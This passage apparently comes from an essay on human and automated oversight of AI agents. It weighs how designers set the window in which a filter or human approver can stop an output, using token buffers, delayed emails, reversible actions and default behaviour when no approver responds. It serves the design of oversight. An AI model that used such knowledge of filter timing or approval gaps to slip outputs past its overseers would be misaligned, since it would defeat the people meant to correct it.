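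A third view is that designers choose where the window closes. Zhai and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss the agent's actions rather than its context. They argue that the unavoidable costs fall only if people change the tools, by adding ways to compensate, making actions reversible from the start or moving irreversible steps to the end. The company newsletter TinyFish applies the idea to human oversight, arguing that a design which relies on a person should specify how quickly that person can respond, how much they can take in and what the system does if they don't respond in time.

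This view fits the evidence best. With the same model writing at the same speed, a filter has no time to act before the reader sees a word if there is no buffer or delay, half a second if there is a 50-token buffer, and 30 seconds if the text goes out as a delayed email. If someone must approve the text, it isn't final until they do. But designers can set the delay only within systems they control. They can hold a message for a day, but they can't retrieve it once the recipient has it or decide how soon anyone will notice that it was wrong.

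A system that asks for approval also needs a default for when nobody responds. For an email or a report, waiting is usually the best default, because the draft will be just as good in an hour. Waiting is a bad default when the command is meant to correct a problem. If an agent asks to block a stolen bank card and the request waits for approval over the weekend, the thief can go on spending.
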